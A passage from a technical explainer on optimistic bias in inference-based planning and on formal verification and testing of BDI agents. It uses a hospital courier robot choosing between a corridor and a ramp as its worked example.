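The same problem arises with probabilities. Some planners treat planning as *inference*: they assume that the task has succeeded and work out which actions would best explain that. The corridor is clear with probability 0.7, and a corridor trip is on time only if it is clear, so

P(clear | corridor, on time) = (0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0) = 1.

This is correct about past trips, since the corridor was clear on every trip through it that arrived on time. It is a mistake only if the robot uses it as a forecast, because the robot would then plan for a corridor that is never blocked.

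Learning from successes alone can distort an agent's beliefs, but *success conditioning* changes only its choices. As *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) explains, the agent takes each action as often as that action appears among its past successes. Suppose the courier robot chooses between the corridor and the ramp by coin toss for 100 trips. About 35 of the 50 corridor trips and all 50 ramp trips arrive on time. The corridor accounts for 41% of the successes, so the robot now takes it 41% of the time instead of 50%, and repeating the procedure moves it further towards the ramp. But if the robot used only the successful trips to estimate how often the corridor is clear, it would count 35 out of 35 and wrongly conclude that the corridor is always clear.

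Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard version, known as *control as inference*. The model includes an extra variable for each step, which records whether the step was "optimal". The probability of "optimal" is e^r, where r is the reward for that step. If the agent assumes that every step was optimal, the probability of a whole course of events τ becomes

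P(τ | optimal) ∝ P(τ) × e^(total reward).

The weighting applies to everything in τ, including events the agent doesn't control. This does no harm if each action has only one possible result. If chance plays a part, the agent values an action by the logarithm of the average of e^value, instead of by the average value of its outcomes. As Levine points out, one very good outcome can dominate this figure even when terrible outcomes are likely, so the agent seeks out risk.

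Suppose the courier loses one point for every 10 minutes. The ramp then scores −2. The corridor scores −1 if it is clear and −4.5 if it is blocked, for an average of −2.05, which is slightly worse than the ramp. Control as inference instead gives

log(0.7 × e^(−1) + 0.3 × e^(−4.5)) = −1.34,

as if the corridor took 13.4 minutes. The implied probability that the corridor is clear is nearly 99%, and the robot prefers the corridor by a wide margin.

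The scale of the rewards also affects the result. If the robot lost one point for every 1,000 minutes, the corridor would count as 20.4 minutes and the robot would choose the ramp. An agent that maximised its average reward would make the same choice at any scale. With control as inference, a programmer could send the robot into the corridor by rescaling the rewards, and probably wouldn't think of that as changing its preferences.

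The standard correction is to restrict what the agent may infer. It looks for the distribution closest to the one above, but only among distributions of the form

q(τ) = P(start) × ∏ P(next state | state, action) × q(action | state).

Only the last factor, the agent's own policy, may vary. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) explains that the agent then believes it has no control over events except through its actions. Without this restriction, it plans as if it could change how the world works to avoid bad outcomes. The corrected agent maximises its average reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The corridor scores −2.05 again, and the courier prefers the ramp, but only by about 51% to 49%.

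For the courier robot, the restriction must also cover the starting state. The corridor is already clear or blocked when the robot sets off, so fixing only the odds of later events would still let it assume the corridor is clear. The version in *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) fixes both the distribution of starting states and the dynamics to the true ones. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes another remedy, which adds an entropy correction to the objective and also leads back to maximising expected reward.

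The optimism can return if a designer uses a different approximation. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), a common simplification without Levine's restriction tilts the inferred dynamics towards high-value states. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that learns a world model and a policy together. The model that scores best under this method stays close to the true dynamics but also leans towards high-value states. If the courier learned about the corridor this way, its wish would be part of its estimate of the odds, and an inspector would find no desire rule that caused the bias.

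Economists use almost the same formula to describe wishful thinking in people. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (Burgh and Melo, 2024) models a person who chooses what to believe. She benefits from expecting good outcomes but faces a penalty for departing from the evidence. Under one standard measure of that penalty, she multiplies the probability that the evidence supports for each outcome by e^(utility/δ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number δ sets how large the penalty is. Under some other measures, she may give a bad outcome zero probability.

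In this model, an agent's beliefs also depend on which action it is considering. Suppose an early delivery is worth 1 to the courier robot, a late one is worth 0, and δ is 1. When the robot considers taking the corridor, it puts the chance that the corridor is clear at 86%. When it considers taking the ramp, where the corridor's state doesn't matter, it puts that chance at 70%. An inspector who asked for the robot's belief about the corridor could get either number.

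### Preferences written as predictions

In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, an agent perceives, learns and acts using a single probabilistic model of itself and its surroundings. *Active inference* (2019) explains that prior beliefs about preferred outcomes replace the reward function. This seems at first to build in wishful thinking deliberately. The courier's designer would write into the model that the robot expects to observe a punctual delivery with a probability of, say, 95%, instead of assigning points to one.

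Millidge and colleagues contrast active inference with control as inference, which keeps the agent's goals in a separate variable. They describe active inference as "contaminating" an accurate model with biases, so that the model predicts the agent's preferences will be fulfilled.

Defenders of active inference accept the bias but deny that it is a fault. According to Millidge and colleagues, they consider biased perception crucial to adaptive action. They see perception and action as one continuous loop, and reject the idea that an agent first forms an accurate picture of the world and then decides what to do. A woman reaching for a cup might predict that her hand will be on the cup, and move her hand until the prediction comes true. This answer is reasonable for anything the agent can control, but the robot can't clear the corridor by expecting it to be clear.

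The mathematics provides a better reply. In the usual version, the agent makes a forecast of what it would observe under each plan and compares that forecast with its preferred observations. The forecast for the corridor still gives a 70% chance of arriving on time. The preference enters only through the score, which is the average of −ln(preferred probability), where lower is better:

- The corridor scores −(0.7 × ln 0.95 + 0.3 × ln 0.05) = 0.93.
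- The ramp scores −ln 0.95 = 0.05.

The robot takes the ramp without any false beliefs about the corridor. The preferred "prediction" is a target. This seems to answer the charge of optimism for any agent that keeps its forecasts separate from its targets. Someone reading the agent's model would still need to know which probabilities are forecasts and which are targets.

Writing preferences as probabilities has another effect that a designer could miss. The full score also subtracts the *information* that the agent expects to gain about things it can't observe directly. Driving into the corridor reveals whether it is clear, which is worth 0.61 here, while the ramp reveals nothing:

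| Preferred probability of arriving on time | Corridor | Ramp | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.32 | 0.05 | Ramp |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.22 | Corridor |

The robot switches to the corridor when the preferred probability falls below about 88%. *Active inference* helps to explain why. A reward-maximising agent tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an active inference agent aims for outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities. A plan that is on time for 70% of trips matches a target of 80% better than one that is always on time. A designer who wrote 80% to mean that punctuality matters a lot would have told the robot to be late on 1 trip in 5.

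What an agent wants can also change its beliefs by affecting what evidence it collects. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) reports this in simulated agents with bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, even though their learning rule did not use their preferences. An agent that committed to relieving one need visited a narrower range of bodily states, and its beliefs about the states it rarely visited stayed close to its initial assumptions.

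Two couriers could come to disagree in the same way. Suppose both start by believing that the corridor is clear half the time, and both learn correctly from every trip. One wants early deliveries and takes the corridor, so after a few hundred trips its estimate is near 70%. The other wants punctual deliveries and always takes the ramp, so its estimate stays at 50%. Neither reasoned incorrectly, and their beliefs differ only because they wanted different things.

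## What can formal verification prove about an agent's choices?

A courier robot that has made a thousand good trips may still go wrong when it receives two reports in a combination it has never met. *Model checking* would cover that combination because it automatically searches every reachable state of a system for violations of a stated property. But it can prove only that property, which someone has to write down. Nobody writes down a hidden bias, so it isn't obvious that this kind of proof can find one.

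### How the search works

An ordinary model checker works on a description of a program. According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), the first significant work on model checking BDI programs translated a variant of AgentSpeak(L) into the input language of the model checker SPIN. If the translation leaves something out, the proof may not hold for a robot running the original program. *Program model checking* avoids this by running the actual code in every way it could run.

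Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) does this for BDI agents. It extends Java PathFinder, a modified Java virtual machine that can save a point in a run, return to it later and continue differently. Gwendolen is a BDI language designed for verification, and AJPF can run its interpreter. In Gwendolen, the courier might look like this:

```
:Initial Beliefs:
open(ramp)

:Initial Goals:
delivered [achieve]

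:Plans:
+!delivered [achieve] : { ~B blocked(corridor) } <-
   enter(corridor), hand_over(sample), +delivered;

+!delivered [achieve] : { B open(ramp) } <-
   enter(ramp), hand_over(sample), +delivered;
```

The curly brackets contain the context conditions. In Gwendolen, `~B blocked(corridor)` is default negation. It looks like the strong negation in the Jason program, so copying the plan across symbol by symbol would change its meaning. Each plan ends by adding the belief `delivered`, which completes the achievement goal. We assume the interpreter takes the first applicable plan, as Jason does.

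Verification also requires simulating the agent's surroundings, so programmers replace its sensors with a short Java program that supplies *percepts*, or reports from outside, at random. AJPF branches at every random choice, so it eventually tries all the combinations. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, change the percepts only when the agent acts, on the simplifying assumption that actions take time and reasoning doesn't. The courier can receive two reports, `clear(corridor)` and `blocked(corridor)`, and each may be present or absent, which makes four combinations. To keep the example small, the reports stay the same throughout a trip.

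The property comes next. AJPF's property language has five operators for looking at an agent and its environment:

| Operator | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs | B clear(corridor) |
| G f | f is among the agent's goals | G delivered |
| I f | f is a goal, and the agent has selected a plan for it | I delivered |
| A f | The last action to change the environment was the agent's action f | A enter(corridor) |
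| P f | f is a percept that holds in the environment | P blocked(corridor) |

Programmers combine these with "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators such as □ (always) and ◇ (eventually). The language has no variables, so a property about every square of a 3 × 3 grid has to list all nine.

AJPF converts the property into an automaton, a small machine that follows a run and detects violations, and then executes it together with the agent. At each random choice, AJPF follows one option to its end, returns to the saved point and takes the next. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains that Java PathFinder also recognizes states it has already reached, so it doesn't explore them again. If a run violates the property, the checker can show it to the programmer as a *counterexample*. If no run does, the property holds for every run possible in that environment.

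### A property that the courier fails

A cautious hospital might require that whenever the courier enters the corridor, it believes the corridor is clear:

□(A enter(corridor) → B clear(corridor)).

We can do the search by hand, because there are only four cases:

| Reports received | Original program | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor (violation) | Ramp |
| `clear(corridor)` | Corridor | Corridor |
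| `blocked(corridor)` | Ramp | Ramp |
| Both | Ramp | Corridor |

In the counterexample, the robot has received no report and drives into the corridor without believing that it is clear. Changing the plan's condition to `{ B clear(corridor) }` fixes this, and the program then satisfies the property in all four cases.

It now has a different fault. When both reports arrive, perhaps from two porters, the repaired robot enters a corridor that it believes to be clear and also believes to be blocked. A second property would rule that out:

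□(A enter(corridor) → ¬B blocked(corridor)).

The original program satisfies this property, but the repaired one doesn't. A program with both tests in the condition, `{ B clear(corridor), ~B blocked(corridor) }`, satisfies both properties.

The courier still never compares the corridor with the ramp. It enters the corridor whenever its records list it as clear and nothing contradicts them. If those records are as out of date as before, it still misses 3 deadlines in 10. The proofs are correct but leave the bias in place, because neither property mentions the ramp.

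To expose it, somebody has to name the alternative. A *comparison property* could require that whenever the robot enters the corridor although the ramp is open, it believes that the corridor is the better route for this trip:

□((A enter(corridor) ∧ B open(ramp)) → B better(corridor, ramp)).

The courier violates this property as soon as it enters the corridor, because nothing in its program ever adds the belief `better(corridor, ramp)`. But the programmer could satisfy the property by making `+better(corridor, ramp)` the first step of the corridor plan. The robot would then add this belief every time it chose the corridor. A model checker would accept this because it treats `better` only as a symbol, regardless of how the belief was added.

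Replacing the last B with P closes this loophole, since the agent's own notes don't count as percepts. A separate component would have to compare the routes and report the result, and the environment program would supply that report on some runs but not others. The corridor plan would need the report in its context condition to pass. The proof would then establish that the robot enters the corridor only after a favourable comparison, although somebody would still have to check the component's arithmetic. The courier properties here are illustrations worked out by hand, not results from AJPF.

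### Why check choices against beliefs?

Dennis and colleagues argue that the crucial question about an agent's decisions is whether it ever deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. Such a proof covers what a robot believes about a corridor, even though patients care whether the corridor is in fact clear. One reason to focus on beliefs is that people want to know whether the agent would decide as a human operator would, given the same information. The other is that a guarantee about the world depends on assumptions about how the world behaves. In a detailed simulation, those assumptions are buried in code, where users and even the modellers may not notice them.

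They therefore replace the requirement □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, with □B¬bad, which they describe as the agent never believing that something bad happens. This description is weaker than the formula, because an agent with no belief either way satisfies the description but violates the formula. The two corridor properties differ in the same way, and the original courier passed one and failed the other.

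Researchers can add assumptions about the world afterwards, as separate statements. In one case study by Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried by an earthquake. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. They then assumed that the sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays in one place, and derived that the robot will actually find the person. They had to state explicitly that the person stays in one place, because the proof fails without that assumption.

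For the courier, the corresponding assumption would be

□(B clear(corridor) → clear(corridor)).

Combined with the first property, this assumption implies what the hospital wants, that the robot enters the corridor only when the corridor is clear. The assumption is false on 3 trips in 10. But a proof about the world requires someone to write down this tacit assumption, and a porter can then point out that it is wrong. A proof about beliefs alone doesn't provide this check, and a wishful courier would pass it too.

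### Satellites and cars

The case study of satellites in low Earth orbit is the most informative in *Practical Verification*, because its programmers hadn't written the code with verification in mind. Each satellite has to move to its place in a formation, and to switch to a spare fuel line if a thruster breaks. The team had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures, and on physical models in a laboratory. Model checking still showed that the software needed several new plans. For instance, the old code didn't handle a report of a broken thruster that arrived after the satellite had given up its manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster that broke again.

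Dennis and colleagues report the size of each search and the time it took on a laptop:

| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If planning and manoeuvres succeed, a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position (no thruster can break) | 33 | 10 s |
| If planning succeeds, it eventually believes that or believes a thruster is broken (any of three can break) | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
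| It eventually believes it is holding its position despite a breakage, if repairs work (only one thruster can break) | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If all four followers respond, the leader eventually believes they are in line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader never believes it has given two satellites the same position | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| A follower reports that it is holding its position only if it believes so | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
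| If all respond, the leader's belief in a square formation eventually gives way to belief in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

These state counts are small for a model checker, and the times are long. The time also depends only loosely on the number of states, because some states require much more logical reasoning from the agent than others.

Another case study is a car with adaptive cruise control. AJPF proved that whenever the car accelerates, it believes itself to be a safe distance from the car in front:

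□(A accelerate → B safe).

The first courier property copies this pattern. In the car, the belief comes from a formula for the safe distance, which another team had already proved would prevent collisions. The agent adds goals, such as driving at the speed limit and keeping to the left-hand lane, and the proof about the agent shows that these goals don't lead it to break the safety rule. The pattern works well for the car because "safe" summarises a sound comparison, whereas the courier's `clear(corridor)` summarises one glance at a corridor.

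### Ethical rules

Researchers have applied the same method to ethical choices. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) does so with AJPF's framework. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Bremner and colleagues, who verified that a robot's decisions, including its choice of plan, obey ethical rules such as saving a human.

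A rule of this kind can make a foreseen side effect count, such as waking patients by driving through the corridor at night. The hospital could require

□(A enter(corridor) → ¬B asleep(patients)),

and AJPF would find the violation, provided that the environment program included reports about sleeping patients. The rule doesn't settle what the robot should do when obeying it would make an urgent sample late. Somebody would have to rank the two rules and add the ranking to the specification.

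### What the agent could have done

Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, offer a way to look for plans that nobody wrote. They start from alternating-time temporal logic, which Léveillé's plan generator also uses, and in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that group A can ensure φ. They add a version in which a BDI agent may use only strategies that it could produce by following its own plans for its own goals. In slightly simplified notation, the formula

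⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ → ⟨⟨A⟩⟩<sub>plans, goals</sub>φ

then means that if the group is physically able to bring about φ, its plans and goals are enough to do it.

If a trolley blocks the corridor, the courier may be physically able to ask a porter to move it but have no plan for asking. If φ is "the corridor becomes clear", the formula is false, which reveals a gap in the plan library that Jason's error log wouldn't show. Yadav and Sardina's own example is a game in which two players compete to carry a piece of gold to a depot. An agent with plans for moving, collecting and depositing can guarantee a win, but if it lacks the plans for collecting, its opponent may win. In both examples, the method finds the missing plan only if the model lists the corresponding action as possible.

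Being able to do something is also different from choosing to do it. The courier has a ramp plan, so it has a strategy that always meets the deadline, and the formula for punctuality is true even if its selection function always picks the corridor. Yadav and Sardina's definitions allow a stricter test of whether *every* choice the plans permit would be punctual. The courier would pass that too, but only because the logic assumes that agents can observe the whole state of the world. Under that assumption, the corridor plan is applicable only when the corridor really is clear, so the out-of-date belief that causes the late deliveries can't exist.

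The logic also limits each plan to a single action. Checking generally takes time exponential in the number of agents and goals, but only polynomial time for maintenance goals that the agent restores after a violation.

### Adding the odds

Verification can also calculate how likely a property is to hold. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes an automatic translation from an agent program to PRISM, a model checker that can do this. The translation gives every belief and plan its own variable and reproduces the reasoning cycle in two steps, first updating the beliefs and then the state of each plan. Users can therefore write properties about any part of the agent's reasoning.

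The hospital could use such a tool to require that at least 95% of deliveries arrive within 30 minutes. If the model included the 3-in-10 chance of an obstruction, the corridor program would be on time in 70% of deliveries and fail the check, while a program that always took the ramp would be on time in 100%. This is the most direct way to detect the courier's gamble, because the requirement specifies punctuality without mentioning either route. But somebody has to measure how often the corridor is blocked and decide that 95% is good enough, and those two tasks are most of the weighing that the program leaves out.

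A robot can also run a model checker while it works. In *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016), a planner lists possible sequences of actions, and the model checker PRISM calculates which is most likely to succeed. This replaces the selection function with a form of Holland's lookahead. A courier built this way would take the ramp if that had the best chance of success, as long as its designers included the deadline in their definition of success.

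### A robot in a nuclear store

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) use Gwendolen and AJPF on a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear waste stores. Ordinary navigation software, which they don't verify, drives the robot. A separate Gwendolen agent watches for obstacles, and its only plan is to stop the robot when it gets too close to something. The agent doesn't choose between routes, so its behaviour is much easier to specify than the courier's.

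Even here, the property lost something on the way from English to logic. The requirement is that the robot must stop *immediately* when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. AJPF can't express explicit times, so the property it checked is

□(B too_close → ◇B stopped),

or "whenever the agent believes it is too close, it *eventually* believes it has stopped". A robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy this. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and leave real-time checking to future work. The courier's deadline would disappear in the same way.

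Two further details affect what the proof shows. The agent's plan ends by adding the belief `stopped` itself, as the courier's plans do with `delivered`, so the agent acquires this belief even if the wheels are still turning. The extract of the verification environment printed in *Safe-ROS* supplies only the percept `stopped`, not `too_close`. If the full environment also leaves out `too_close`, the agent never believes it is too close, and the property holds trivially. A programmer can check for this by also asking AJPF to prove that the agent *never* believes it is too close, which should fail if the environment does supply `too_close`.

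Besides using AJPF, Benjumea and colleagues modelled the component that passes the stop signal to the wheels and used another tool, Dafny, to prove that a stop request always overrides the navigation software. They also tested the whole system in the laboratory, where they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path and it stopped every time. In simulation, the safety agent stepped in so often that they had to adjust the navigation software. They note that stopping isn't always safe, since the robot may stop beside something hazardous.

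An earlier design for the same industry gives the BDI agent more to decide. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose that a BDI agent make a robot's high-level decisions, such as which waypoint to visit next, and that machine learning be limited to narrower jobs, such as classifying images. AJPF could then check the decision-making code before the robot runs. They suggest checking, for example, that the agent eventually believes it has reached its destination. They had not built the system when they described it.

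### State explosion

Critics of model checking object that the number of states grows too fast. Two yes-or-no reports give the courier's environment four possible combinations, and ten give it 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten can change at each of three actions, there are more than a billion possible sequences. For the satellites, letting any of three thrusters break increased the search from 33 states to 16,609, although the property being checked also changed.

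One response is to verify the parts of a system separately. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) uses AJPF to check only the part of a robot that makes high-level decisions, against a contract stating what that part guarantees. Other methods can then check the other parts. Dennis and colleagues likewise checked their search robot separately from a second robot that lifts rubble, then combined the results by logical deduction, explicitly assuming that messages between the robots always arrive.

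The other reply is to leave some inputs out. When the search for the satellite's recovery from a breakage became too large, Dennis and colleagues allowed only one of its three thrusters to break. They state this restriction openly, which is much better than hiding it in a model, but the result doesn't cover two thrusters failing together, when a recovery plan might matter most. Similarly, if a hospital left rare reports out of the courier's environment to save time, the result wouldn't cover those reports. These replies seem good enough for agents that make a few decisions from a few reports, such as the courier and the nuclear safety agent. There is less evidence for agents with many goals. *Model Checking of vGOAL* notes that the main earlier approaches didn't specifically discuss how to handle them.

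### A proof of the wrong sentence

The other common objection is that the specification may be incomplete or wrong, which faster computers wouldn't fix. Archibald and colleagues verified a model of a delivery drone that has three plans for fetching an object, each using a different flight path. The model had 44 states, and every property held, including that when the drone finishes a task, it eventually records a success and not a failure. The three plans have the same context condition, and no property compares the paths, so a drone that always took the most dangerous path could satisfy the same properties.

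A specification can also be weaker than its writers intended. One of the satellite properties, in English, is that the leader never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions at once. The printed formula requires only that a satellite with the left position doesn't have both the middle *and* the right, so a satellite assigned to the left and the middle would satisfy it. The "and" may be a misprint for "or", but AJPF would check either version without reporting an error.

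Defenders can reply that this is a reason to write better specifications, and that a precise sentence is easier to criticise than an unstated intention. Benjumea and colleagues wrote their requirement in a restricted form of English that a tool translates into logic, which makes a slip like the one above less likely. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest also translating the logic back into English, so that people without training in logic can check that the verified properties match what they need.

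This helps a good deal with badly written properties but less with missing ones, because a correct translation of an incomplete list is still incomplete. Even the comparison property covers only the ramp, so a courier that satisfied it might still never phone the porter. Plain English does let more people look for the gap. A nurse who read "whenever the robot enters the corridor, it believes the corridor is clear" might well ask why it doesn't take the ramp instead.

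## What can testing find, and how many tests would it take?

A tester runs the robot and uses a rule, called the *test oracle*, to decide whether it behaved correctly. Testing works on the finished robot in a real building, whereas model checking needs a simulated environment. But each test covers only one run, so how much testing can establish depends partly on how many different runs are possible.

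### Counting the runs

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, counted the ways a BDI agent can carry out a goal. They define a run as the sequence of actions the agent tries, including which ones failed. They ask for tests that cover every possible run, a standard known as *all paths*. This is demanding, but they argue that it suits agents whose earlier actions affect what happens next. For the courier, taking the ramp at minute 25, after a failed trip through the corridor, differs from taking it at minute 0.

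Let S(x) be the number of ways in which x can succeed, and F(x) the number of ways in which it can fail. A single action has one of each. If a plan does x and then y, both must succeed, so

S(x; y) = S(x) × S(y)

F(x; y) = F(x) + S(x) × F(y).

In most BDI systems, a goal fails only when all its alternative plans have failed. For a goal with j plans of the same shape p,

S(goal) = the sum, for i from 1 to j, of j!/(j − i)! × F(p)^(i − 1) × S(p)

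F(goal) = j! × F(p)^j.

Here i is the number of plans the agent tries, and the factorials count the orders in which it might try them. With two plans, the formulas reduce to S(goal) = 2S(p) + 2F(p)S(p) and F(goal) = 2F(p)².

The courier's goal-plan tree, with its two routes and its two ways of handing over the sample, is small enough to work through:

- Reaching the laboratory takes one action, so it can succeed in 1 way and fail in 1 way.
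- Handing over the sample has two plans of one action each. It can succeed in 2 + 2 = 4 ways and fail in 2.
- Each route plan does one and then the other. It can succeed in 1 × 4 = 4 ways and fail in 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.
- Delivery has two route plans. It can succeed in 2 × 4 + 2 × 3 × 4 = 32 ways and fail in 2 × 3² = 18.

That makes 50 runs, which a tester could try in a day or two. If the robot never tried a second plan after a failure, there would be only 10.

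The numbers grow very quickly in larger trees. Winikoff and Cranefield give these figures, with the Daimler row assuming one action in each plan:

| Program | Succeeding, no second tries | Failing, no second tries | Succeeding, with second tries | Failing, with second tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 goals, 62 actions | 128 | 614 | 6.3 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| 91 goals, 363 actions | 1,594,323 | 6,337,425 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
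| Daimler workflow, 57 goals | 294,912 | 812,651 | 9.7 × 10¹¹ | 6.3 × 10¹¹ |

At one test a second, testing every possible run of a program with two plans for each goal and three layers of goals would take more than 750,000 years. Winikoff and Cranefield were surprised by how much the number of possible runs grows when an agent can try another plan after one fails.

The first two programs are artificial, with the same number of plans for every goal. The Daimler program is a real one for managing business processes, and its less regular tree gives fewer runs than its size would suggest. Even so, its developers reported that finding context conditions that worked in all their test scenarios was a big challenge.

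To check whether every program has too many paths to test, Winikoff and Cranefield counted the paths through ordinary programs made of sequences and if-then choices, without loops. With 62 statements, such a program has at most about 7 billion paths, compared with nearly 25 trillion for the BDI program with 62 actions. Most ordinary programs have far fewer than the maximum. Of the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, only 32 reach the maximum of 12 paths, and the average is 4.4.

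The totals for BDI programs assume that the agent might try its plans in any order. Winikoff and Cranefield allow this because different plans may be applicable at different times. If every plan in the 62-action program were always applicable, and the interpreter always took them in file order, the same method would give about 55 million runs instead of nearly 25 trillion, because the agent would never try the other orders. Testing all of those runs at one a second would take less than two years.

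Some agents can run without limit. The failure plan in the courier's Jason program sets the delivery goal again without recording which plans the robot has already tried. If nobody can receive the sample, the robot may keep driving up the ramp for ever. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that this way of handling failure makes the number of behaviours infinite, so a tester has to decide how many repetitions to cover.

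Failed runs are also hard to produce. Suppose a program has three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and three layers of goals, and each action fails 5% of the time. The top goal fails 72% of the time without second tries and 0.81% of the time with them. A tester would therefore have to run the agent with second tries about 120 times, on average, to see one of its 2.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ ways of failing.

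Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing a whole BDI system can't show that it is correct. Preventing the agent from trying another plan when one fails would make testing easier, but would remove much of the reason for using such an agent. They compare this to certifying a pilot, who can't be tested in every possible emergency, and recommend safeguards around the agent where mistakes would be serious.

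### Covering every branch

In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) repeated the analysis with a weaker standard called *all edges*, which requires the tests, taken together, to follow every branch in the program at least once. If a plan has two subgoals and each can succeed in four ways, the *all paths* standard requires testing all 16 combinations, but four runs are enough to cover each way once.

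For the program with 62 actions, this reduces the number of tests from nearly 25 trillion to 141. The last column below gives the most that an ordinary program of the same size could need, if 1% of its statements are exception handlers, which deal with errors:

| Actions or statements | Tests for the BDI program | Most tests for an ordinary program |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 141 | 122 |
| 363 | 6,391 | 1,801 |
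| 776 | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 10,777 | 4,362 |

The BDI program needs more tests in three of the four cases, so Winikoff upholds the earlier conclusion that such programs are usually harder to test. He calls covering all edges a minimum, and repeats that covering all paths may be more appropriate for an agent whose history matters.

Tests that satisfy all edges can still miss a fault that depends on a combination of branches. Suppose the courier first has to collect the sample, which sometimes needs a second try, and then deliver it along a corridor that may be blocked. One test could have a slow collection and a clear corridor, and another a quick collection and a blocked corridor. Together they cover both branches at each stage. But if the battery can last through either delay but not both, neither test will find the fault.

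Even testing all paths does not account for the values the program works with. Winikoff and Cranefield count "corridor fails, ramp succeeds" as the same run whether it ends at minute 28 or minute 45. A tester could therefore watch all 50 of the courier's runs without checking its deadline.

### Testing one event at a time

A tester can run unit tests on a single plan or event instead of the whole agent. A program generates combinations of beliefs, triggers the event under each one, and checks which plans are applicable. The expected results can come from the agent's design documents, which may state when each plan should apply and whether more than one may apply at once.

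The courier's event is the new goal "delivered". The records may or may not contain `blocked(corridor)`, `~blocked(corridor)` and `open(ramp)`, which makes eight combinations:

| Applicable plans | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| One | 4 |
| Both | 2 |

If the design requires exactly one plan to apply in every case, the test finds four faults. In two of them no plan applies, so the robot would stop when the ramp was closed. In the other two both plans apply and their order in the file decides the route, so this simple test locates the courier's hidden bias. The test doesn't establish which route is right, and it wouldn't flag the last two cases if the design allowed both plans to apply.

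Winikoff and Cranefield think generating test cases automatically is promising, but warn that an agent may still need a very large number of them. They also doubt that testing subgoals separately can provide assurance about the whole agent, because it is hard to cover every situation in which the agent might attempt each subgoal. For example, the courier's hand-over could work whenever the robot arrived by minute 20 but fail at minute 45 because the technician had gone home.

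### Planting faults on purpose

*Mutation testing* measures how good a set of tests is. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on all of them. A test "kills" a faulty copy, or *mutant*, if it distinguishes the mutant from the original. A mutant that no test kills may point to a gap in the tests.

In *Mutation Testing for Jason Agents*, Huang, Alexander and Clark (2014) proposed 24 rules for making mutants of Jason programs. Some delete a plan, a belief or a context condition, and another swaps two neighbouring steps in a plan. They built 13 of the rules into a tool called muJason and tried it on a simulated robot that finds garbage on a grid and carries it to an incinerator. They wrote ten tests that together met three earlier coverage standards for BDI agents, and counted a mutant as killed if it left any garbage behind.

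Many of the surviving mutants were harmless, but one contained a real fault. The original robot remembers the last place where it found garbage so that it can return there after visiting the incinerator. The mutant adds each new place to its memory without removing the old one. If it passes an earlier place on the way back, it stops there and searches squares it has already cleared, and it can run out of time. The robot never passed an earlier place on its way back in the ten tests. Huang and colleagues worked out a layout that would expose the fault and added it to the set.

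The test oracle checked only the garbage. A BDI agent's beliefs are readable, so the oracle could also have checked that the robot held exactly one "last place" belief. That check would have exposed the fault in any test where the robot found garbage twice.

None of the 24 mutation rules swaps two plans in the file. But suppose a tool deleted the courier's belief `~blocked(corridor)`. The mutant would always take the ramp and never be late, whereas the original misses 3 deadlines in 10. A tester who checked only that the sample arrived would see no difference and would classify the mutant as *equivalent* to the original. Mutation testing uses the original program as its standard, so it treats a bias in the original as correct behaviour.

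*Semantic mutation testing* leaves the program alone and changes how the interpreter runs it. Huang and Alexander (2015), in *Semantic Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Systems*, made nine such changes to Jason. One of them made the interpreter select every applicable plan, when it would normally take only the first. They tried the changes on two example programs that come with Jason, using randomly generated tests:

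| Program | Tests | Changes that could affect correct behaviour | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A household robot that fetches beer | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Two teams competing to mine gold | 102 | 4 | 3 |

The gold-mining tests detected the change to plan selection, but the 40 household tests didn't. The change matters in the household only if the fridge is empty when the owner reaches his drinking limit, because two plans then apply at once. None of the random tests produced that combination. Huang and Alexander suggest writing the context conditions so that at most one plan can apply at a time, which would also remove the courier's dependence on file order.

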